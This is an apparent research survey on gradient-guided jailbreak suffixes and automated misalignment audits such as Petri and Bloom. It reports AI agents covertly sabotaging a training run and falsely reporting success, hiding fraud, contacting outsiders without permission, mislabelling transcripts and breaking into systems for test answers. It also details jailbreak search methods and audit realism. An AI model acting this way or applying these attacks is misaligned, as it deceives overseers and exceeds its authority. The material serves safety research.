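Testers with access to a model's internals can calculate which changes to a prompt would bring the model's output closer to a chosen target, and keep making those changes. The resulting prompts often look like random words and symbols. They can get past safeguards that stop ordinary requests, but nobody would type them by accident, so it isn't obvious what they reveal about the model.

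### How gradient-guided search works

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) introduced short token sequences that cause errors on many inputs. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) developed a version for chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. Its method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a 20-token suffix to a request and changes only the suffix.

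The search needs a target that a program can score. Zou and colleagues chose an opening that agrees to the request and restates it, because a model that begins this way usually goes on to comply. Without the restatement, a suffix could get an agreeable opening by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke. The search tries to minimize:

loss = −log p(target opening | request and suffix)

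If the opening has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its overall probability is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to change one token of the 20-token suffix, too many to test at every step. The gradient gives a quick estimate of how each change would affect the loss. GCG uses it to shortlist 256 replacements for each position, picks 512 of these 5,120 candidates at random, calculates their exact losses and keeps the best. After 500 steps, it has tested 256,000 suffixes.

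To find a suffix that works on many requests, the program adds up the losses for 25 of them. A suffix optimized this way on Llama 2 7B Chat succeeded on 84 of 100 other harmful requests.

### Transfer between models

The most surprising result was that suffixes also worked on commercial models whose weights Zou and colleagues had never seen. The table gives success rates for 388 harmful requests. The single suffix came from a search on four small open models, two Vicuna and two Guanaco.

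| Target model | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

These were leading models in 2023. The rate for GPT-3.5 may be high partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses, which would make the two models unusually similar. Running the search for too long also reduced transfer, because the suffix became too closely fitted to the models it was optimized on.

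Some early success rates also come from lenient scoring. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which followed Zou and colleagues' scoring procedure, counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry", so a nonsensical response would count as a success.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) used Llama Guard as the judge instead and tested transfer to 13 open models. It reproduced the result for GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. Suffixes optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco did not raise the average success rate on three models trained for safety with human or AI preferences. Suffixes didn't even transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

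Later studies also found that transfer is unreliable. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports rates from 0% to 61%, depending on the models involved. *Snare* (2026) found almost no transfer between a model and a lightly fine-tuned version of it.

A suffix that works for a wide range of requests can still fail on other models. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested newer models on hidden instructions (prompt injection), using strings that had worked on the small model Qwen3 4B. The strings succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen3 models, at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

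Hofer and colleagues also replaced GCG's gradient with random proposals, and the search worked about as well on the tasks they compared. Repeated selection therefore seems to matter more than the gradient.

### Defences

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, found that removing or replacing a single token stopped more than 70% of these strings from working. The strings are also about as improbable as random tokens, so a filter that rejects very unlikely text can catch many of them.

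*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes a defence with a guarantee. It removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If an attacker adds 20 tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so a filter that flags the original request will block the prompt whatever the suffix is. The guarantee covers only suffixes up to a chosen length, and it fails if the filter misses the original request. Repeated checks also increase false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks would block about 19% of harmless prompts (1 − 0.99²¹).

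Attackers can adapt to simple filters. Zou and colleagues point out that in image recognition, attackers defeated such detectors by optimizing against the detector and the model together.

### The case that the strings are artifacts

There are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, and a search that tests thousands and keeps the best may find one that makes a model produce almost any output. Cherepanova and Zou tested this by searching for strings that would make a model print a particular sentence without being asked to. Vicuna 7B printed 66% of the chosen Wikipedia sentences, 40% of the news headlines and 81% of the toxic sentences. These results don't show that Vicuna tends to recite Wikipedia or be abusive in ordinary conversations.

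But the search couldn't force every output. When the target was a sequence of random tokens, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. On Vicuna, its success rate for ordinary sentences fell from 91% for targets of up to 10 tokens to below 20% for targets longer than 22. Some strings contained clues about the target, such as "wiki" when it came from Wikipedia, although the target sentences never included that word. The strings mainly steer a model towards text that it already assigns a fairly high probability.

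### The case that they exploit real features

The opposing view comes from research on images, where tiny changes can make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such changes exploit real patterns in the data.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function *f* of the input, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the correct label *y* is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. Suppose the average is 0.8 for one feature and 0.3 for another, and an attacker can reduce either by 0.5. The first feature is robust because its average only falls to 0.3, while the second falls to −0.2 and is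 therefore useful but not robust. Ordinary training uses both features because both improve accuracy.

To test whether adversarial changes contain useful information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image just enough for a standard classifier to assign it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. The labels looked wrong to a person, who would see obvious dogs labelled as cats. Yet a new classifier trained on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test images, compared with 10% for guessing.

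A little of this could have come from visible features that the alterations happened to strengthen. In a second version, every class was consistently relabelled as another, so visible features pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier still reached 43.7% accuracy, so the alterations must have contained information about what real cats and dogs look like.

This would also explain why attacks transfer between models, since models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile features. The types of network that learned most from the altered images were also the most vulnerable to transferred attacks. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that sceptical research groups replicated and extended the results. However, Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't use such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*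 (2023) also objects that a real feature should be useful to models trained by other methods.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, looked for a similar effect in text. They searched for unreadable versions of short passages from which two models could reconstruct the originals, then asked five other models questions about them. The passages described invented things, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The five models answered 80% of the questions correctly from the unreadable versions, compared with 98% from the readable passages and 54% from passages with shuffled words and added symbols. The unreadable versions therefore carried meaning that other models could use, though leftover keywords probably account for much of the score.

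Fine-tuning on unreadable instructions also worked about as well as fine-tuning on readable ones. This is weaker evidence for hidden meaning, because Llama 3 8B did slightly better still on one set of common-sense questions after training with the instructions left blank.

A jailbreak suffix, by contrast, only has to prevent a refusal. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) found that features taken from harmless data can serve as adversarial suffixes. This supports the idea that suffixes can contain meaningful patterns, but it doesn't establish that most of them do.

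### What a suffix does inside the model

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a direction in a model's activations that strongly affects whether it refuses. Researchers find it by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. In a small model, an adversarial suffix suppressed activity along this direction much more than random suffixes did. The suffix also shifted attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, away from the harmful request and onto itself.

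In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and measured how far each suffix pushed activations away from the refusal direction. A suffix that lowers a request's score along that direction from 5 to 1, for example, has a push of 4. Suffixes with a stronger push tended to work on more requests. Similarity of meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one worked on the other.

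Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced the effect of these suffixes to the few formatting tokens that a chat system inserts just before the model's reply. When they blocked information from flowing from the suffix to these tokens, nearly all previously successful attacks failed. Most failed attacks succeeded after the researchers copied in the attention output at these tokens from a successful attack. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to dominate these tokens more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

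Ben-Tov and colleagues then weakened the strongest 1% of connections from the user's message to the formatting tokens. Attack success fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2 2B, 16% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most about two percentage points.

A single fix stops most of these suffixes, so most of them probably belong to one failure class, however different their tokens are. The findings also partly reconcile the two views, because the individual string is an artifact but it interferes with a mechanism the model uses for ordinary refusals.

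### Capability, bypass and tendency

A successful string might support three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the model can produce the output, that its safeguards can be bypassed, or that it tends to behave this way.

To show that a model has a capability, testers have to establish that the content came from the model and not from the string. A string of 20 tokens can carry about 300 bits, which may be enough to specify a short sentence. This makes one of Cherepanova and Zou's experiments harder to interpret. They attacked a version of Llama 2 that developers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books, and their strings made it print 36% of 60 chosen statements about the books, compared with 66% for the original model. Some knowledge may have survived, but testing that would require a control with false statements of similar length and style. If strings could force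 the model to print those just as often, the result would be weak evidence that it remembered the books.

The evidence is better when the search targets only an agreeable opening to the response and the model supplies the rest. If a single suffix works on 100 requests, it can't contain the answers to all of them. Someone still has to check the answers, since a model can comply without knowing how to do what the user asked. Failing to find a string that works is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found GCG ineffective on both models it studied and had to take suffixes from another collection.

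Optimized strings are most useful as evidence that a safeguard can be bypassed. If a model refuses a request both alone and with a random suffix, but complies when the optimized suffix is added, then the optimized suffix got past the safeguard. Testers should run the complete system, including any filters, and report how many suffixes they tried. They should also consider who could carry out the attack. People with a model's weights can often weaken its refusals by fine-tuning it, so a suffix may add little to what they can already do. For a model available only through an interface, the risk depends on whether suffixes found on other models also work on it, or whether attackers can find suffixes using only its responses.

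Showing that a model tends to fail requires measuring how often it fails on ordinary inputs. If 3,000 randomly sampled requests produce no failures, the true rate is probably below 0.1% (3/3,000 is the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence). A suffix chosen from 256,000 candidates because it caused a failure can't be used to estimate this rate. Searches over realistic requests use inputs closer to ordinary ones, but they also need a representative sample to estimate the rate.

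Meade and colleagues' results show that a model's responses to requests without a suffix can be a poor guide to how vulnerable it is to suffix attacks. Without a suffix, a model fine-tuned to imitate Llama 2's responses gave harmful responses to only 0.2% of harmful requests, compared with 0% for Llama 2. Yet models fine-tuned on examples of good responses were, as a group, much easier to attack with suffixes than models trained on preferences. The low rates were measured only on harmful requests, so they don't describe behaviour in everyday use.

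Replacing an optimized string with natural text can show whether a failure depends on strange input. Melamed and McCabe (2023) did the reverse in *Prompts have evil twins*, finding unintelligible prompts that reproduced the effects of natural ones. But two prompts can produce the same output for different reasons. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) found that machine-generated and natural prompts rely on different "knowledge neurons", the units involved in recalling facts.

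Testers therefore also need evidence that optimized and readable attacks share a mechanism. They could weaken the connections that Ben-Tov and colleagues identified and see whether readable attacks fail too. The existing evidence suggests only partial overlap. Optimized suffixes dominated the formatting tokens at least 1.5 times as strongly as a handwritten jailbreak did. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that, for attacks that start the model's reply with agreement, blocking some of the attention to that opening raised refusals only from 3% to 24%. R2D2 was trained against optimized strings but remained vulnerable to requests in the past tense.

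### Restricting the search to fluent text

One way to make a search produce readable prompts is to penalize unlikely text:

loss = −log p(target opening) − λ × log p(prompt)

Suppose λ is 0.02, a readable prompt has a log-probability of −40, and an unreadable one has a log-probability of −200. Their penalties are 0.8 and 4, so the unreadable prompt has the lower total loss only if its loss on the target is at least 3.2 lower.

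A language model can also write and revise the prompts. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with one such method, TAP, in which a model develops several lines of attack and drops the weakest. On Qwen3 4B, reusable attacks from TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for GCG, and carried over better to tasks outside the search. They were also easier to diagnose, because a developer can see that a model obeyed a false claim of authority but can't learn much from reading a string of symbols.

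Fluency alone doesn't explain the difference, because TAP's success also depended on GPT-5 writing its attacks. When the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote them, TAP's success rate fell to 10.7%, well below GCG's. Even with GPT-5 writing the attacks, TAP succeeded only 4.7% of the time against GPT-5 itself, and never on a group of tasks that the search hadn't used. Some separate evidence suggests that readable words help. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites a finding that the machine-generated prompts that transfer best contain more English words.

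Restricting the search to fluent prompts also rules out most of the search space. If only 20 tokens are plausible at each position, about 10²⁶ of the 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token strings are fluent. *Unnatural language processing* cites earlier work in which making machine-generated prompts more like language reduced their performance. A fluency penalty also favours prompts that resemble existing text, so it may steer the search away from failures that nobody has written about. Some strange inputs also occur in practice, since AI agents read damaged files, logs and badly formatted web pages.

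Even fluent text can be something few users would write, such as an elaborate message from a fictional security administrator. Testers could begin with an unrestricted search, then look for realistic inputs that affect the model's internal activity in the same way. If they find some, users may encounter the failure by accident. If a thorough search finds none, the weakness probably matters mainly when someone is deliberately attacking the model.

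## Generated scenarios that test for misaligned propensities

Developers also need to know what a model does when nobody is attacking it. A misaligned propensity is a model's tendency to act against its developers' or users' intentions when nobody has asked it to, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. Such tendencies are harder to search for than jailbreaks, partly because it is harder to define what counts as a failure. When a tester asks for something harmful, the judge only has to decide whether the response provides it. But people can reasonably disagree about whether a model has failed if it finds evidence of fraud while managing a company's email and reports it to a regulator.

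The tests also take longer, because a model can only work against its users once it has a task, a reason to depart from it and the means to do so, and setting this up can take dozens of turns. A search on the scale of Rainbow Teaming would require far more compute if each prompt were a long conversation.

The target may also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters less for jailbreaks, since dangerous instructions are just as dangerous whether or not the model recognized the test. But when the test is for propensities, a model that recognizes it may behave better than it would in real use, or worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

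### How Petri runs an audit

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this kind of testing, in October 2025. A test, or audit, works like this:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, which describes in ordinary language the scenario or behaviour to test.
2. A language model called the auditor makes a plan. It writes the target's system prompt (its standing instructions), invents a user and defines tools, such as an email account.
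3. The target responds. If it uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so the target can "send" an email without anyone receiving it.
4. The auditor continues the conversation, for up to 30 turns by default. If the target resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else.
5. A judge model scores the transcript on dimensions such as deception, and people read the most concerning transcripts.

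One built-in seed tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise) towards a user in a manic episode. The seed is a single paragraph, and the auditor invents everything else, according to the tool's documentation, *Inspect Petri*. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains the tool, and the current version has more than 170 seeds and 38 dimensions, each scored from 1 to 10.

Rollback helps to find failures but exaggerates how common they are, because each new branch gives the target another chance to misbehave.

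Petri has no archive and no novelty reward, so its variety comes from the seeds and from what the auditor makes up. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), each seed names a type of failure chosen by people and tells the auditor to invent a new scenario for it instead of reusing a known one. Because the auditor invents the scenario, two runs of the same seed can differ in many ways at once. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that this makes repeated runs hard to compare.

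### The first study

Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds, covering deception, sycophancy, self-preservation, power-seeking and several other behaviours. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, about 0.15, slightly below GPT-5's. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o had the highest scores, from 0.42 to 0.44. Anthropic cautioned that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which complicates the comparison.

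The absolute scores mean little, because they depend on what share of the seeds give a model the chance to misbehave. A model that deceives users at every opportunity would have a deception rate of only 10% if a tenth of the seeds gave it an opportunity.

The study's main example was whistleblowing. Several models tried to report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders when simulated developers gave them powerful tools, wide access to information and explicit freedom to act alone. Anthropic had already described this behaviour in its report on Claude 4, but Petri made it easy to vary the scenario one factor at a time. Removing the explicit freedom to act usually reduced whistleblowing most.

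Some models also tried to blow the whistle on harmless "wrongdoing", such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models were following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm. If so, developers might not fix the problem by teaching a model to care more about harm, since it could still react to anything that resembles a scandal. The researchers thought of removing the wrongdoing, and automation let them quickly test the idea across several models.

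### Making tests harder to recognize

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two sources of evaluation awareness. Some clues that a scenario is a test come from the simulated environment, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool that gives inconsistent results. Others come from the task itself, such as a scenario that gives a model unusual authority and conflicting goals. Testers can remove clues from the environment, but removing clues from the task may also remove the situation they want to test.

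Petri 2.0 added a classifier that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Researchers also revised the old seeds by hand, adding specific names and background, and wrote 70 new ones. For Claude models, the classifier and revised seeds together reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%, measured by how often the models mentioned being in a test.

The revised scenarios hid opportunities for misbehaviour among mundane material and introduced them later, which unintentionally caused some targets to miss them. If a model doesn't notice an opportunity, we can't infer from its good behaviour that it would have declined to take it. A search that makes its scenarios subtler should therefore check that the target noticed the opportunity.

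*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured realism by showing a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which was the audit. This method doesn't rely on what the target mentions. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the real transcript for the audit. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%.

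Petri's audits for cheating on programming tasks scored only 4.6% for realism. The score rose to 32.8% after Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work from. But the same materials left the score near zero in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown. Rewriting that scenario's seed instruction raised the score to 15.0%, and adding the materials raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations about harmful topics for tests. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* similarly found that better-worded user messages were not enough, because harmful scenarios and unnatural conversations still made the audits recognizable as tests.

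This is a serious problem in searching for new failures, because the worst ones may occur in the situations that look most like tests.

### What more realistic audits find

Anthropic released Petri 3.0 in 2026 and handed its development to Meridian Labs, partly so that people would see Petri's results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs the target inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, with that program's own system prompt and tools.

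*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested this add-on and a method called critique refinement. Before the auditor acts, a copy of the target model criticizes the draft action for looking like part of a test. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy chooses the version that looks more like real use. With four drafts and two rounds of revision each, the realism win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The audits were therefore still easy to recognize, especially for the stronger models.

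The changes affected both the number and the kinds of failures. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's worst behaviour was drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, when it had been bluntly told to ignore wrongdoing and had nobody else to contact. The refined audits didn't put it in this situation, and it raised its concerns with the people it was working for instead. In the refined audits, Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to go along with harm that arose gradually in routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often reported doing things it hadn't done and skipped required approvals during long tasks.

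People supplied the seeds, which were all recognizable kinds of misbehaviour, but nobody asked for this change in the mix of failures. Changing how a scenario unfolds can evidently expose behaviour that a longer list of topics would miss. Some of the change in the mix came from audits drifting away from their seeds, especially with GPT-5.5, although its concerning behaviour also declined in audits that stayed on topic.

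Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computing power to give ordinary Petri more turns and rollbacks. The most concerning branches contained worse behaviour than the refined audits but were much less realistic. A search that rewards only bad behaviour could therefore drift towards scenarios that the target recognizes as tests, much as other searches collect cases that their judge has misjudged.

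Realism doesn't necessarily make models behave worse. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a Google study of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced sabotage to nearly zero. Some failures in artificial scenarios may be caused largely by the scenarios themselves.

### Bloom and the measurement of one behaviour

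*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a second Anthropic tool, which measures how often a model shows a behaviour that a researcher has already chosen, since finding one example doesn't establish how common the behaviour is. A model first uses the researcher's description to work out how the behaviour might appear, then writes scenarios to elicit it. Another model plays the user and simulates any tools, without rolling back the conversation. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the elicitation rate is usually the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

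Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten versions of Claude that they had instructed to show odd behaviours, such as forming excessive emotional bonds with users. Bloom distinguished nine of them from ordinary Claude. The tenth had been told to promote itself, but ordinary Claude did so about as often.

Bloom's diversity setting controls how many of its tests are separate scenarios and how many are variations. For 50 tests with a diversity of 0.2, it generates ten separate scenarios and four variations of each, so reporting only the number of tests would make the search look five times as broad as it was. Results also depend on which model runs the conversations. GPT-5 barely elicited one planted trait, an increasingly peppy manner, which other models elicited clearly. A low elicitation rate can therefore mean that the model running the conversations was poor at eliciting the trait.

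Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a later version that writes both the seeds for Petri and the judge's scoring guide from one description of a behaviour. This saves a lot of work, but if a transcript contains an important failure outside that description, the judge might not score it. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to find behaviours and Bloom to measure them.

### AlphaPetri evolves the seeds

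AlphaPetri is a proposal to automate seed writing. Language models suggest seeds, and the program checks them for realism, tries them in short audits and uses the promising ones in full audits. It then rewrites and recombines the best. It keeps one archive of high-scoring seeds and another of seeds that differ from one another.

The program also gives a bonus to seeds that trigger behaviours few other seeds trigger. It calculates a behaviour's rarity as 1 minus the share of seeds that trigger that dimension in Petri's scoring. If 12 of 15 seeds trigger deception and one triggers power-seeking, deception has a rarity of 0.2 and power-seeking about 0.93. This should push the search towards power-seeking, but it can only direct the search to dimensions that somebody has already defined, as is also true of the cells in Rainbow Teaming's grid.

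In a small pilot, AlphaPetri's developers evolved 15 seeds to elicit deception from Kimi K2 Instruct. Four succeeded, compared with 5 of 15 human-written seeds. With samples this small, the true rates could plausibly range from about 11% to 52% for the evolved seeds and 15% to 58% for the human-written ones. The human-written seeds came from Petri's original collection, which covers many behaviours besides deception, so the comparison may have favoured AlphaPetri.

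A bigger problem is that one of the published examples explicitly requests deception. It tells the target to prepare a certification for regulators that disguises discrimination in a lending system. The target complied and added misleading material of its own, but this is closer to cooperating with a harmful request than to deceiving someone unprompted. MiniMax M2 also served as both a seed writer and the judge, so the search could have favoured scenarios that that model in particular would rate as deceptive.

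The developers then tried 43 evolved seeds, including the original 15, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found one case of deception and several other failures. The judge labelled one of these failures as helping terrorism, though it concerned financial cybercrime. A poor set of labels can hide what a search has found, as with the past-tense requests filed under slang.

The pilot shows that a program can at least sometimes write working seeds. People chose deception as the target, and the program contributed the settings and details. A better test of its novelty would compare it with random rewriting of the same seeds. The test would then check whether a fix for the failures found with human seeds also stops the failures found with evolved seeds.

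### Four failures found with human help

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, started with their own ideas about where an AI agent might cause harm. They wrote scenarios set in simulated workplaces, ran them in Petri, and revised them after reading the transcripts. They report four kinds of failure: covert sabotage, help with fraud, deliberate mislabelling of transcripts, and coaching an employee to leak information.

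In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro is a research agent on a fictional Google DeepMind project. The team plans to remove parts of a model's internal activity related to introspection. The files show that Gemini has objected, that the project lead has restricted its ability to post messages, and that the training run will start soon. In one transcript, Gemini replaced the data for the intervention with zeros, so the training ran without removing anything. It then reported success and didn't admit what it had done until the project lead asked direct questions.

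Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and 11 of those interventions were covert. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once in 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Open interference was more common. Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work in 13 runs but told the team each time.

In this scenario, people supplied the dispute, the earlier objections and the access that made sabotage possible. Gemini responded by hiding its actions, and it did so using several methods. In another run, it altered the training program and invented the results the team expected. These methods are all one kind of sabotage, and it isn't clear whether they would need different fixes.

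In the fraud scenario, a founder who is closing a company has transferred $35,000 to himself. GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, explained away a question about it and removed the transfer from a spreadsheet. It altered company records in 13 of 20 runs. In other runs, it noticed the fraud and contacted the lawyer or investors from the founder's laptop without permission. Repeated runs of a scenario built around one temptation therefore exposed two opposite mistakes. A fix that only made the model more determined to prevent fraud might make it assist with fraud less often but contact people without permission more often.

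In the leaking scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 works at a fictional version of Anthropic that is exaggerating a safety result. After managers dismissed its concerns and the system blocked its email to outside auditors, the model gave evidence to a nervous employee and helped her write a message to researchers at other companies. The seed instructions barred the auditor from ever suggesting outside disclosure, so the model came up with this plan itself, although the scenario included an outside channel that the employee could use.

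An automatic search would probably have missed the coaching. Lynch and colleagues have no reliable judge for it, because each step can look reasonable by itself. Instead, they counted how often models leaked information directly, which Opus 4.5 did in none of 20 runs.

### When the judge shares the target's values

Lynch and colleagues noticed the first examples of mislabelling while reading audit transcripts, rather than by designing a test for it. A Claude judge had wrongly labelled some Claude models as having followed instructions when they had refused on ethical grounds. The researchers then ran a controlled experiment in which they gave judges 18 transcripts of Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing an operator's instructions, and varied what they told each judge about how its labels would affect training.

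| Judge | Wrong labels if a correct label would discourage refusals | Wrong labels if a wrong label would discourage refusals instead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The large drops show that many of the wrong labels depended on the stated consequences. In the first condition, GPT-5.5 mislabelled only 11.1% of transcripts and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%. These two models may not be more reliable in general, since the transcripts concerned surveillance and AI welfare, which Claude models often treat as morally important. Clearer instructions and an option to decline reduced the mislabelling but didn't eliminate it.

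An auditor related to its target may therefore share its blind spots or defend its choices. When Lynch and colleagues asked Petri's auditor to label the target's behaviour in a similar setup, Opus 4.6 was wrong in all ten runs and GPT-5.4 in none. Using judges from several developers should help, but people still need to read some of the transcripts. In a separate test of Anthropic's pre-release audit, the automated auditor exposed one of three saboteur models on its own, and a person reading transcripts found the evidence needed to catch the other two.

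### How far to trust the frequencies

Lynch and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as estimates of how often models fail in real use, because they searched for interesting failures and adjusted the scenarios to the models they were testing. They developed the sabotage scenario, for instance, mainly through trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. Gemini's 95% intervention rate shows that its behaviour in that scenario was consistent, but another model with a lower rate might fail just as often in a scenario tailored to it. Small revisions to a scenario can also change the rates. Opus 4.5 leaked information more often in earlier versions of the leaking scenario, where the employee was more active.

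Evaluation awareness adds more uncertainty. In 12 of 20 runs, Gemini mentioned that the sabotage scenario might be a test. It covertly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether suspicion affected its behavior. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from transcripts in which the model didn't mention a test, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. They cite an experiment in which suppressing signs of evaluation awareness inside Sonnet 4.5 raised its blackmail rate in an older scenario from 0% to about 7%.

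### A failure that people described only afterwards

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and accessed the answers to a test. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) divides the incident into four behaviours: misusing shared systems, asking other agents for help, sharing solutions and security weaknesses, and using those weaknesses to reach outside systems. Standard alignment tests did not measure most of these behaviours.

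Slocum and colleagues built an auditor on top of Petri and gave it a general description of each of the four behaviours, with little or no information about the incident. It elicited all of them from publicly available models, though asking other agents for help was by far the hardest to elicit. If a behaviour appears in 2% of audits, for example, a tester needs about 80 audits for an 80% chance of seeing it. Adding a model that reviewed earlier audits and suggested new approaches reduced the computing power needed for an 80% chance by a factor of 2.2.

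A test can also cause the behaviour it measures. In the hand-built version of the incident, some agents obtained the scoring program and inferred that asking other agents for help, which was the misbehaviour under study, would raise their score. The researchers excluded those runs.

An automated audit could probably have produced these behaviours before July if someone had thought to describe them. Slocum and colleagues didn't try to automate coming up with such descriptions, which they consider an open problem. More computing power made a rare behaviour easier to find once people had described it, but the description came from a real break-in.

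## Searching ordinary requests and records for failures nobody named

Slocum and colleagues had to describe each behaviour before their auditor could look for it. Other methods require less description in advance. They search for failures in the kinds of request people ordinarily send, in tasks a model invents, or in records of what AI agents have already done.

Deployed models receive so many ordinary requests that even rare failures can happen often. If a model fails on one request in a million, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of exposing the failure, but a billion real requests will produce about 1,000 failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts such risks from the test requests most likely to produce the behaviour. However, the method starts from a known behaviour, and developers also need to know which requests cause failures.

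### Searching for kinds of request

A prompt tuned word by word, even a readable one, may never occur again. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, therefore search for whole categories of request that make a model break a principle its developers want it to follow. They use four models besides the target:

- A category generator writes descriptions such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."
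- A request generator writes requests that fit the description.
- A scorer estimates how badly the target's response breaks the principle.
- A filter estimates how openly a request asks for bad behaviour. Requests that do so too openly get the lowest possible score.

Both generators were trained on 1.4 million opening messages from public datasets, mostly of real conversations with chatbots, so they should produce requests like those people send. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already described each message by ten attributes of its tone, style, content and formatting.

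The scorer learned from pairs of responses in which GPT-4.1-Mini had picked the worse one. If one response scores 2 points higher than another, there is an 88% chance that it is the worse of the two (1/(1 + e⁻²)). The scores have no natural zero, and scores for different principles aren't comparable. A category's score is the average over 16 requests.

Rahn and colleagues search for high-scoring categories in two ways. One is Category-Level RL, which uses reinforcement learning to train the category generator on pairs of categories. If one category scores 5 and the other 2, the update makes the generator more likely to produce the first. The request generator stays fixed, so training can't push it toward strange requests. But the categories become very specific, sometimes with more than ten attributes, and the requests become more alike.

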